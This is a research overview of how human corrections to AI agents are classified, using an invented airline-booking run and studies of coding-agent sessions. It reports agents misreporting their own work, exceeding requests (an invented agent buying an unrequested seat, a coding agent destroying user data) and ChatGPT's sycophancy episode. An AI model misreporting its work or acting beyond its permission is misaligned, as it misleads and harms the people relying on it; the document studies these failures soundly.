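# Taxonomies of human feedback on AI agent behaviour: content accuracy, tone, reasoning steps, tool use and format

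## What is feedback on an AI agent, and what can it be about?

Feedback on an AI agent is information about how the agent did a task, which a person or a program gives to help the agent do better in the same run or later ones. It may be a click on a thumbs-down button or a page of comments from a specialist. A correction is feedback that something the agent did should have been different. It may concern a wrong fact, an unsuitable tone, a faulty step of reasoning, a bad use of a tool or a wrong layout. Sorting corrections by what they are about is useful because different problems need different repairs. A wrong price may come from an outdated document, while adding one line of instructions may stop the agent from apologising too much.

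### What an agent does, and what it leaves behind

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database search or a command that changes a booking. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request to run a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

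An agent's trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of one run, with its messages, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

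A reader can object to the facts, wording or layout of a chatbot's answer. An agent's run contains all of these, plus every choice the agent made along the way. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, one run may mix planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, writing to users, recovering from errors, and bookkeeping such as formatting. Runs are also long. Zhang puts web-browsing tasks at 10 to 30 turns and software repair at 20 to more than 100.

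Finding a mistake in such a record takes work even for specialists. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 failed runs from τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays a shop's customer and an agent serves it. The median run had 36 steps, and annotators needed 20 minutes on average to read and label each one. A real customer sees only the messages. A bad lookup at the start also affects the steps that follow, so somebody may notice the fault far from where it began.

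### Five kinds of correction in one invented run

In this invented example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight from Friday to Saturday because of a storm, and to show the available flights in a table. The airline has issued a storm waiver that removes the change fee for every fare class. The agent looks up the booking and works out from the fare class that a $75 fee applies. It then opens the waiver but doesn't recalculate the fee. It describes three Saturday flights in a paragraph, quotes the $75 fee and apologises five times. When the customer picks a flight, the agent calls the tool that cancels bookings instead of the one that changes them.

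| Kind of correction | Fault in the invented run | What someone might write |
|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | The agent quotes a $75 fee where none is due | "There is no change fee under the waiver." |
| Tone | It apologises five times | "One apology is enough." |
| Reasoning steps | It works from the fare class before reading the waiver that overrides it | "Look for a waiver before you apply the fare rules." |
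| Tool use | It calls the cancel tool instead of the change tool | "You cancelled my booking. I asked you to change it." |
| Format | It returns prose | "I asked for a table." |

Real test tasks use a similar setting. The airline agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, books, modifies and cancels reservations under a written policy. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists separate commands for cancelling a reservation and updating its flights. The airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) includes a warning that the software does not check certain rules, so the agent must make sure they apply. In such a setup, a mistaken cancellation can go through without an error message.

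The five kinds overlap. In the invented run, the agent got the fee wrong because it made its checks in the wrong order, so correcting the content and correcting the reasoning would address the same mistake at two points. Content can also be wrong when the reasoning is right, since an agent may check everything in the right order and then miscopy the fee. Reasoning and tool use are even harder to separate. Opening the waiver is itself a tool call, so a complaint about the order of lookups could reasonably go under either heading.

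Other corrections don't clearly fit any of the five labels. The *τ²-Bench* policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes before changing the database. An agent could get the fee, tone, tool and table right and still need correcting for skipping this confirmation. *PersonaForge* (2026) used a word list to find corrections in users' conversations with agents. The largest group, about 7,000, concerned "context loss", roughly the agent losing track of what came before, compared with about 1,900 for format errors.

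Even content accuracy is not a clear-cut category. *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a case study by the data-software company Databricks, describes an agent that recommends a function found in several versions of the database language SQL. The answer is correct in general but useless to the people asking, because they use PostgreSQL, which lacks the function. The expert's correction conveys a local expectation more than a fact. So the five kinds are a working division, good enough for many cases.

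### The same complaint in different forms

What a correction is about is separate from the form it takes. Feedback on the five apologies, for example, is about tone in each of the following forms. A customer could give the conversation two stars, or a reviewer could compare two drafts and prefer the one with a single apology. Someone could also write a critique, which is a correction in words that explains what was wrong, edit the reply by deleting four apologies, or demonstrate by writing a model reply from scratch.

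Published schemes often concentrate on such properties. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sets out nine dimensions of feedback. These include whether feedback judges one behaviour or compares several, and whether it covers a single step or a whole run. None of the nine classifies feedback by what it is about.

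The source of feedback matters too, because a correction can be wrong. A customer who insists that no fee applies may be thinking of a waiver that ended yesterday. The system in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until the agent's own observations support or contradict it. Feedback may come from an ordinary user, a domain expert, a stronger model, a simulated user or a program, and a result with one source may not hold for another. Some record-keeping tools make it easy to tell human sources apart. For example, Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets* describes attaching ratings, comments and expected answers from developers, users and experts to the trace.

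A correction also has a scope, the range of future tasks to which it applies. "One apology is enough" may hold for every customer, whereas "there is no change fee" is true only until the waiver expires. Scoping means working out that range, and assignment means working out which component of the system to change. A component is a part that can be adjusted separately, such as the search-query writer or the stored instructions.

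### How much a correction tells the agent

Specificity is how much information a correction carries, and three levels are enough for most purposes. A supervisor reviewing the cancelled booking could give only a verdict ("That was wrong"), identify the problem ("You cancelled a booking that the customer wanted to keep"), or give the fix ("Call the change tool with this booking number and the Saturday flight").

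Separately, feedback can apply to a whole run or to a single step. A thumbs-down on the cancel step is still only a verdict, but it is much more useful than a thumbs-down on the whole run because it narrows the search for the problem to one action.

An experiment in which a program gave the feedback shows the levels in practice. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had language models plan moves in a text adventure game, and a checking program rejected impossible commands. In one game the model planned to open a chest that was already open. In the least detailed version of the feedback, the program reported only that this command was not admissible. Another version added a label for the error, its location and the rejected command, and the most detailed version also listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point. Even that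 list is not quite a fix, since the model still has to choose a command.

The levels also do not always build on one another, since people can state a fix without explaining the problem. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which users of coding agents corrected or clarified something, with a language model helping to label them. Users pointed out a discrepancy in 178 messages, but only 43 of those also stated a requirement for the desired result. Another 152 messages contained a preference, a requirement or some context without naming any discrepancy, and these were often fixes with no diagnosis.

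Research on human learners has long made similar distinctions. *Supporting comprehension*, a study of practice tests, distinguishes between telling students whether they were right, giving them the correct answer, and giving them elaborative feedback. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and found that the effect of feedback depended substantially on the information it carried. It therefore makes sense to measure how specific feedback on agents is, though findings about students are poor evidence for how a language model will respond.

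### Why a thumbs-down is so hard to use

Now suppose the airline customer clicks thumbs-down and leaves. The click could be about the wrong fee, the apologies, the order of checks, the cancellation, the missing table, or any combination of these, which makes 31 possibilities. A developer who guesses "tone" may trim the apologies and leave the tool error in place, and the next customer would lose a seat too.

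This is the credit-assignment problem, which means working out how much each intermediate step contributed to the final result. *InT* (2026) defines it that way for chains of reasoning, and it is harder for agents. In a common style of training, each run receives a scalar reward, which is a single number such as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program subtracts from that number the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If three of four attempts succeed, the average is 0.75 and the failed run gets −0.75 before any rescaling. Simple methods then apply that figure to everything the model wrote in the run, including the correct booking lookup. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

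In principle there is a clean way to measure the credit due to one action. Return to the moment before it, try an alternative, and compare the results:

credit = average reward with the action taken − average reward with the alternative

The runs behind both averages must start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. For the airline run, this would mean restoring the reservation database to just before the cancellation, then finishing the task many times with the cancel call and many times with the change call. This is rarely possible in a live booking system, and the result also depends on which alternative one picks.

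An agent can also get a bad result without making a bad decision. Zhang separates decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose poorly, from information gaps, where it lacked information it could not have obtained. If none of the agent's tools could open the waiver, quoting $75 was reasonable, and the toolset needs fixing.

Meng, Uhlenhuth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Introducing Agent Bricks*. They write that feedback often comes as a thumbs up or down, which doesn't show which of an agent's many components to adjust. They were launching a product that accepts written guidance, so they had a commercial reason to make this point, but the airline example supports it.

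In May 2025, OpenAI explained that an update to ChatGPT had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The updated model became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. A thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", the company wrote in a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, but the changes had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the thumbs data were at most part of the cause. Still, a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same in such data as one for a flattering answer.

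### Complaints and failures are different things

A feedback taxonomy sorts what people say should change, while a failure taxonomy sorts what went wrong in the run, whether or not anyone complained. For example, the airline customer objects to a $75 fee, and an engineer who examines the trajectory finds that the agent read a waiver too late.

The two can also differ on which fault matters. Barke and colleagues label each failed run by its critical failure step, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The airline agent could correct the wrong fee in its next message, but it may not be able to undo the cancellation if someone else has bought the seat. The cancel call would then be the critical step, even though the faulty reasoning came earlier. Their nine categories include one for invalid tool calls, but it covers malformed requests, and the cancel call was well formed.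 It would probably count as a failure to follow instructions. None of the categories covers tone. Some cover problems outside the agent's conduct, such as a system that cannot be reached or under-specified user intent, which was the most common label in the 39 retail failures and applied to a third of them.

There is also no standard taxonomy of failures to borrow. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) collected more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers and merged them into six groups. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead divides failures by whether they appear in the trajectory's reasoning, control flow (the order and ending of steps) or actions.

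In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when a developer pushed back, then labelled the symptom and the cause separately. On a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers chose the same labels more often for symptoms (79% of the time) than for causes (65%). Barke and colleagues got strong agreement on causes, but their annotators had whole trajectories and a checklist to work with.

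Counting complaints also misses some failures. If a developer rewrites the agent's code without complaining, Tang and colleagues have no pushback to count. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of people using conversational agents, some participants stopped giving feedback once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice.

Sometimes the agent gets blamed for a fault in its instructions. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two airline rules, one saying that basic economy flights cannot be modified and the other that any reservation, including basic economy, can change cabin. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a *τ²-Bench* flight-booking task and came up with a better solution for the customer, but the test marked the run as a failure.

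## How has feedback to language models been classified?

Feedback on language models has no standard classification. Researchers have built several schemes for different purposes. FELT, a framework that borrows from education research, sorts feedback by the information it contains. A scheme for chat logs sorts it by what users do after a bad answer. A taxonomy from Google lists the behaviour that programmers want from coding agents. Failure taxonomies such as MAST sort the mistakes in agent runs. Most of these schemes do not sort feedback by what it is about.

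### FELT and the information in feedback

*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) proposed the FELT framework because researchers were designing written feedback for language models by intuition. One team might give a list of mistakes and another a reminder of the task, so nobody could compare their results properly. The paper drew on research into how people learn, starting with a review of 15 influential models of feedback in education.

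Several parts of FELT come directly from that research. Kulhavy and Stock (1989) separated verification (whether a student's answer is right) from elaboration (everything else a comment may contain). Hattie and Timperley (2007) argued that effective feedback covers what the goal is, how the learner is doing and what to do next. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), however, found that feedback made performance worse in 38% of the cases they analysed.

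FELT stands for feedback, errors, learner and task. The learner is the language model, including what it knows from training and how it takes in feedback. The task has a difficulty, a set of instructions and either a limited or an open-ended set of correct answers. Errors are the mistakes a model could make on that task. Borges and colleagues left motivation and emotion out of the framework, though both matter a great deal for students.

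They describe the content of feedback along ten dimensions. The table applies each one to a correction from the airline example, "Look for a waiver before you apply the fare rules."

| Dimension | What it describes | The waiver correction |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Level of detail, from the whole task down to single words | One part of the procedure |
| Applicability of instructions | Whether there are instructions, and whether the learner can use them | One usable instruction |
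| Answer coverage | How much of the learner's answer the feedback reflects | Only the fee calculation |
| Target coverage | How much of the desired performance it takes into account | Only the order of checks |
| Criteria | Whether it judges overall quality, particular qualities or none | None stated |
| Information novelty | How much of it the learner did not already have | Depends on the agent's instructions |
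| Purpose | Improving performance or clarifying the task | Improving performance |
| Style | Simple or technical language | Simple |
| Valence | Praise or a need for improvement | Need for improvement |
| Mode | One medium or several | Text only |

None of the ten directly separates a wrong fact from a bad tool call. Criteria comes closest, since a comment may judge a single quality such as fluency. The five kinds of correction fit better under FELT's errors component, which the framework leaves largely open because possible errors vary with the task.

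The first version of *Let Me Teach You* (2023) also contained nine simpler categories. Three are kinds of verification feedback: an overall grade, a grade for each part or criterion, and a statement that the answer contains mistakes, perhaps with their types. The fourth is the correct answer. The other five are kinds of elaboration, which may concern the response as a whole, its mistakes, the task's requirements, how to do the task, or general problem-solving strategy.

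Under the coding rules for these categories, a comment that describes a mistake and its likely source is "mistakes elaboration", and any part that explains how to correct the mistake is "procedural elaboration". The paper acknowledges that some of the worked examples overlap.

A small experiment in the same version tested two of the categories. GPT-4 summarised 50 research articles for lay readers, then revised each summary after receiving either a reference summary or a general description of a good one. One of the researchers graded the summaries. Both kinds of feedback improved them on average, and the general description helped more, though it also led GPT-4 to add promotional words such as "groundbreaking". Neither kind depended on what GPT-4 had written, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of correcting particular mistakes.

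In a later revision, Borges and colleagues divided feedback content into four broad areas: the learner's current performance, the goal, the procedure for the next attempt, and peripheral information such as a clarification of the task. They also replaced length, one of the original ten dimensions, with target coverage. They say that FELT is grounded only in theory so far, and that nobody has yet confirmed that all ten dimensions affect how models respond.

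### What users do after a bad answer

FELT helps someone who is designing feedback. A company with a million old conversations has a different problem, which is finding the feedback that users have already given. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, built a scheme for this purpose. It has five categories:

- **Repeat or rephrase:** the user makes the same request again, often in other words.
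- **Make aware with correction:** the user points out that the model was wrong and adds information about the error or how to fix it.
- **Make aware without correction:** the user points out that the model was wrong and adds nothing, as in "That's incorrect."
- **Ask for clarification:** the user asks for something that the previous answer should have included.
- **Positive feedback:** the user thanks the model or confirms that it did well.

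Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text with little interpretation. They took the negative categories from patterns that Petrak and colleagues (2023) had described in dialogues. They dropped one category, for users who ignore an error and carry on, because those users leave no feedback. They used a language model to sort the feedback and extracted about 174,000 examples from one million conversations.

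Different categories of feedback can also be used differently in training. When a user rephrases a request and gets a better answer, the two answers can form a pair with the later one preferred. A correction may contain the information the answer lacked, while a bare "that's wrong" can only mark the answer as an example to avoid.

The scheme classifies feedback by conversational move, so it largely doesn't record what went wrong. "That's wrong" belongs in the same category whether the user means the price, the tone or the layout. The categories also partly reflect how specific the feedback is, although "make aware with correction" combines comments that explain a problem with comments that give a fix. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts the categories but defines "make aware with correction" more narrowly, as a reply that includes instructions for correcting the answer. "You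 cancelled a booking that I wanted to keep" clearly fits the original definition, but arguably not the narrower one.

Deciding what counts as feedback can be difficult. In one conversation, a model explained that it was an AI language model, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The automatic method classified this as a request for clarification, but the researchers considered it a new question. An alternative scheme by Shaikh and colleagues (2025) has seven categories of user response, based on how speakers establish mutual understanding. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, five of them correspond to the categories above, and the other two, next turns and follow-ups, are not feedback.

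Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reused the scheme in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, but had to add a separate check of scope. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has made a correction, but other people asking for pasta may not want a vegan recipe.

### Rules that programmers write in advance

Programmers often put standing instructions for a coding agent in a file that the agent receives before each task. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 91 such files from Google projects to work out what behaviour people want. They collected the files in July 2025, about a month after Google introduced such files. Two researchers read 15 files and developed a set of codes, and a language model then applied the codes to the rest. This produced 15 behaviours grouped under four expectations.

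| Expectation | Examples of behaviours, with the share of files that mention them |
|---|---|
| Adhere to standards and processes | Follow project workflows (92%); follow established best practices (45%) |
| Ensure code quality and reliability | Maintain code style (57%); build robust software (46%) |
| Solve problems effectively | Understand the project before acting (90%); check work (37%); stay on task (10%) |
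| Collaborate with the developer | Communicate effectively (31%); seek help (25%); learn from feedback (14%) |

These files are instructions, so they only partly count as feedback. Some rules look like responses to past irritation, such as a ban on beginning messages with "Great" or "Certainly". The percentages show the share of projects that had a rule on a subject, which may differ from how often agents got it wrong. None of the 15 behaviours is simply getting facts right, perhaps because few people would think to write "be correct" in an instruction file.

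In a longer version of the study, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) define each behaviour. "Communicate effectively" covers both how the agent formats its output and how it reports progress, so complaints about tone and layout can fall into the same category. After interviewing 15 engineers and analysing requests to a prototyping agent, the team added that expectations change with the type of work and over time. For example, someone sketching a new app probably cares less about local naming conventions than someone changing code that a bank relies on.

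### Failure taxonomies

Cemri and Pan (2025) based MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, on agent trajectories rather than people's preferences. They divided the failures into 14 modes in three categories and built a language-model judge to label further runs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, summarises the categories as failures of specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify or properly end the task. The modes include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, and taking actions that don't match the agent's reasoning.

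An agent that apologises five times could annoy a customer without matching any of MAST's failure modes. Dong and colleagues criticise MAST and a similar taxonomy, TRAIL, for focusing on the system. They argue that such taxonomies cover capabilities that are necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be helpful.

Failure taxonomies also depend on the systems they are based on. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context, and tried to match the failure modes it found to those in MAST. Some had no equivalent there, such as failing to discover what another agent can do. Conversely, MAST's modes for lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps assume a shared process, which these agents lacked.

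### The airline corrections under four schemes

The codes below are one reasonable way to classify the five airline corrections. The Google and MAST entries are only the nearest fits, because neither scheme was meant for airline customer service.

| Correction | FELT's simpler categories | Conversational scheme | Google behaviour | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no change fee under the waiver." | Correct answer | Make aware with correction | Check work | Verification failure |
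| "One apology is enough." | Procedural elaboration | Make aware with correction | Communicate effectively | No clear match |
| "Look for a waiver before you apply the fare rules." | Procedural elaboration | Make aware with correction | Understand the project before acting | Disobeying the task specification, if the policy sets the order |
| "You cancelled my booking. I asked you to change it." | Mistakes elaboration | Make aware with correction | Stay on task | Reasoning–action mismatch, if the agent had reasoned that it should change the booking |
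| "I asked for a table." | Task elaboration | Repeat or rephrase | Communicate effectively | Disobeying the task specification |

The conversational scheme puts four of the five complaints in one category, so a developer with only those labels could not tell the complaint about the apologies from the one about the cancellation. FELT separates more of them, but its labels depend on the wording. If the customer had written "The $75 fee is wrong", the label would change from correct answer to a form of verification, although the comment would still be about content accuracy.

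Coding under MAST requires reading the agent's trajectory as well as the customer's words, for example to check whether the agent planned to change the booking before it called the cancel tool.

### Checklists and review forms

Some checklists come closer to sorting feedback by what it is about. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in 100 model answers and explain why. The researchers grouped the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking it, then gave the list to four new annotators as checkboxes.

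The reasons for disliking a passage are grouped into poor content, misleading sourcing, problems of craft and style, and other issues. Specific reasons include factual errors, wordiness, an unsuitable tone and ignored instructions. No category covers bad tool calls, because the model answered from a document that the researchers supplied. CH-Wang and colleagues expect tasks such as tutoring or writing code to need new taxonomies.

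Review forms for agents include kinds of feedback that other classifications leave out. The closest match to the five kinds of feedback in this report is HumanSignal's *Agent Evaluation*, a template for its annotation software Label Studio. Reviewers rate individual steps, including reasoning and tool calls, as correct, partial or incorrect. The default tags include "hallucination", "stale_data", "wrong_tool" and "verbose", and a separate set of scores covers tool use and whether the agent followed the requested format and scope. The template has no tag for tone, but customers can edit all the labels.

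*Trajectory Evaluation*, a form in Potato, another annotation tool, instead divides errors into reasoning, execution and safety. It draws on *TRAIL* (2025), whose categories for errors in agent runs are reasoning, planning and execution. Potato's example settings put factual errors under reasoning, and a wrong tool or wrong arguments under execution. They also record severity, subtracting 1 point from the run's score for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. None of the five kinds of feedback records severity, though an extra apology should clearly lose fewer points than a lost seat.

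Other products leave the classification to the customer. Contextual AI lets administrators choose the reasons that users see after a thumbs-down, and define the error categories that reviewers apply later. Pydantic's *Human Review* lets reviewers give a verdict of pass, neutral or fail, with a comment and tags. None of these products or research schemes uses exactly the five categories of content accuracy, tone, reasoning steps, tool use and format.

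### Where the five kinds overlap

The five kinds of feedback overlap partly because content, tone and format are qualities of what the agent produces, while reasoning steps and tool use are parts of how it works. A single fault can therefore appear in both the process and the result. Potato files factual errors under reasoning, which makes sense if the reviewer is looking for the step that produced the error, but a customer who knows only that the price is wrong would have no reason to file it there.

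Labelling the cancelled booking a tool-use error does not identify what needs repair, because three different faults could lead to the same customer complaint. The agent may have reasoned that changing a flight means cancelling it and booking again, in which case its instructions need to explain the procedure. It may have reasoned correctly but called the wrong tool, which is a reasoning–action mismatch in MAST. Or the cancel tool may be wrongly described as one that "updates" a booking, in which case the description needs correcting.

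Tone and format can be hard to separate too. A customer who says a reply is "too long" may dislike chatty phrasing, want a table instead of paragraphs, or need only half the facts. CH-Wang and colleagues put both wordiness and tone under craft and style, and have no separate category for layout.

Letting people choose several labels avoids some of these forced choices. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each passage they highlighted, counting likes and dislikes, and Dong and colleagues allowed up to three codes for each rule. However, the labels' shares then no longer add up to 100%, and a developer still has to decide which part of the agent to change. Tang and colleagues recorded the symptom and the cause separately for coding sessions, which helps more with that decision but requires someone to find the cause first.

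### What the five kinds leave out

An agent can exceed its permission while getting everything else right. Suppose the airline agent moves the flight correctly, then uses the customer's saved card to buy a better seat. It called the right tool with valid details, but nobody asked for the seat. Potato has a "scope_violation" label for such cases, and Google's taxonomy includes the expectation that an agent stay on task. Labelling this a tool-use error would lead a developer to inspect a tool call that worked as designed.

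Misreporting is also hard to classify. If the agent cancels the booking and then writes "Your flight is now on Saturday", the statement is false, so the complaint could count as content accuracy. But checking the airline's policy would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to compare the message with the tool calls and their results. CH-Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for documents, with separate categories for factual errors and for misrepresenting what a source says.

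The five kinds also have no obvious place for complaints about when an agent asks questions. Among the Google projects, 25% had rules about seeking help or clarification, while 20% had rules about inferring what the user wanted from context. Both can be sensible, since users want an agent to ask before it deletes a database but not before every small edit. MAST has a failure mode for not asking for clarification, but a user who writes "Stop asking me" has the opposite complaint.

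If a form offered only the five kinds of feedback, people would have to file most of these complaints under tool use or content accuracy. The tool use count would then include both a mistyped booking number and an unauthorised purchase, although the first may need only an input check and the second a limit on what the agent is allowed to do.

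## What do people correct when they work with agents, and how precisely do they say it?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers working with coding agents. In the largest study, by Tang and colleagues, developers most often objected that the agent had broken an instruction they had already given, and seldom that it had issued a malformed command. Developers' messages vary a lot in precision. In a smaller sample from coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 59% of corrective or clarifying messages stated what the user wanted, while the other 41% pointed out a problem without saying how to fix it.

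### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues combined two collections of sessions. The first contains 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, recorded with SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent alongside the code. The other 5,785 sessions came from a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Some agents worked inside a code editor, and others ran from the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

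The researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection may make sense only alongside a request from several messages earlier. The model wrote a record of each episode in which a developer pushed back, with quotations as evidence. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong. Some criticised behaviour that the developer had not complained about. Others said the agent had skipped a step, although it could have done the work outside the chat log. A second pass by the same model removed such records and kept 16,118. Two researchers then read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage.

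The table lists the seven symptoms (what the agent did wrong). Tang and colleagues did not use the five kinds of correction, so the last column gives only the nearest kind for each symptom.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration | Depends on the constraint |
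| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | No clear match |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed | Content accuracy, loosely |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year | Content accuracy |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code | Reasoning steps |
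| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape | No clear match |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | Used a command separator that the system did not accept | Tool use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one symptom. Faulty code, misdiagnosis and malformed commands are the only symptoms that clearly match one of the five kinds. Even if they never occurred together, they would cover just 32% of episodes. Counting misreported work as content accuracy raises the maximum to 55%, which still leaves at least 45% of episodes without a clear match.

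Some of those episodes could still be about tone, tool use or format. If a developer asks for a table and gets paragraphs, the agent has broken a stated constraint about format. The label records that the developer had already given an instruction, but not what it was about. Both facts matter when fixing the problem. A developer who has never mentioned tables can add a line to the agent's instructions, but repeating an instruction the agent has already ignored may achieve very little.

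Tang and colleagues list no separate symptom for tone or format, partly because they looked only for departures from what developers had asked for or meant. They left out preferences because they judged that chat logs give too little evidence of them.

The mix of complaints also varies by setting. Broken constraints appeared in 49% of episodes from command-line sessions and 32% of those from code editors, while faulty code appeared in 8% and 23%, respectively. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting itself may not have caused these differences.

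Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code because tests can check it, while honest reporting and respect for a developer's rules are harder to measure. If they are right, people will increasingly complain about behaviour that a program can't easily check.

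### Causes and repairs

The cause labels are less informative than the symptom labels. The most common cause, at 36.5% of episodes, is a failure to follow a clear instruction. Under the labelling rules, this label applies only when no more specific explanation fits, so it often just repeats the symptom. It covers 74% of the broken constraints. In another 26.9% of episodes, the cause was not clear from the log.

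The remaining causes give a developer more to work with:

- The request was ambiguous or incomplete (15.4%).
- The agent acted before looking at the project closely enough (11.1%).
- The agent knowingly went beyond the request (9.5%).
- The agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation (4.3%).
- The agent followed a default habit despite an explicit preference (2.4%).

Unclear requests caused 44% of the cases in which an agent misread what the developer wanted. In these cases the agent had made a plausible guess, and a clarifying question might have prevented the complaint.

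A resolution was visible in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.3%). The others did not necessarily end badly, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. Among the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 91.5% covers only resolved episodes, so it is not a success rate for pushback, which occurred in all 16,118.

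Malformed commands are a partial exception. Among those with a visible resolution, agents had corrected about 20% themselves, because the command line often reports such errors at once. This is probably part of why developers complain about them so rarely, since users have little reason to step in when an agent reads the error message and tries again. The 2.9% share is therefore a poor measure of how often agents misuse tools.

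In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and reduced trust for the developer. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes involved damage that was not. In one of those 11, an agent helping with a login system made changes that destroyed user data, and then nearly did so again.

Problems also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session on the same project also had at least one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. This may be because corrections don't carry over between sessions, or because some projects are harder for agents than others.

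### How often users push back

SWE-chat contains sessions that developers chose to make public. They recorded the sessions with Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs what an agent did and which code the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent, as in "you changed the wrong file". In a rejection, the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what would be right ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work ("I get a 404 now").

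These types partly reflect how specific the feedback is. A rejection usually gives only a verdict, a failure report describes a problem, and a correction often includes a fix. The scheme uses "correction" more narrowly than usual, since the word normally also covers rejections and failure reports.

In the September 2026 version of the data, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

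In the first release, in April, the rates were about 41% for pushback and 5% for interruptions. Between the two releases, the dataset more than tripled in size, grew from 205 to 707 code repositories and included more sessions with agents other than Claude Code, so the increase in pushback does not show that agents got worse. Within the September data, the rates stayed fairly stable from January onwards. The share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59% between the releases.

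Almost half of all turns is a very high rate, partly because the definition of pushback includes changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the agent may have done exactly as the user asked. The model that labelled the messages was also instructed to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases containing words such as "wrong" or "undo".

Tang and colleagues report a much lower rate, about 0.05 episodes per user message in command-line sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. They grouped related messages into one episode, required evidence that the developer objected, and told their model to record only problems that held up the work. The two studies' correction rates for command-line agents differ by a factor of about nine, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

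In both studies, two people labelled the same sample independently and settled their disagreements. To check reliability, the researchers then compared a model's labels with the agreed ones.

| What they labelled | Agreement between two people | Model's match with the final human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the problem was resolved (Tang and colleagues) | 92% | 96% |
| Symptom (Tang and colleagues) | 79% | 84% |
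| Severity of damage (Tang and colleagues) | 71% | 64% |
| Cause (Tang and colleagues) | 65% | 72% |
| Whether a message was pushback (Baumann and colleagues) | 94% | 79% |
| Type of pushback, if any (Baumann and colleagues) | 89% | 67% |

People agreed more on how a user had responded than on why the agent had gone wrong, but the rows are not strictly comparable because agreement is easier with two options than with seven.

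The last two rows also show that the 45.7% figure is rough. Baumann and colleagues chose a small, cheap model to label the messages because each label required reading the whole conversation up to that message. The model's labels for whether a message was pushback differed from the human labels about one time in five.

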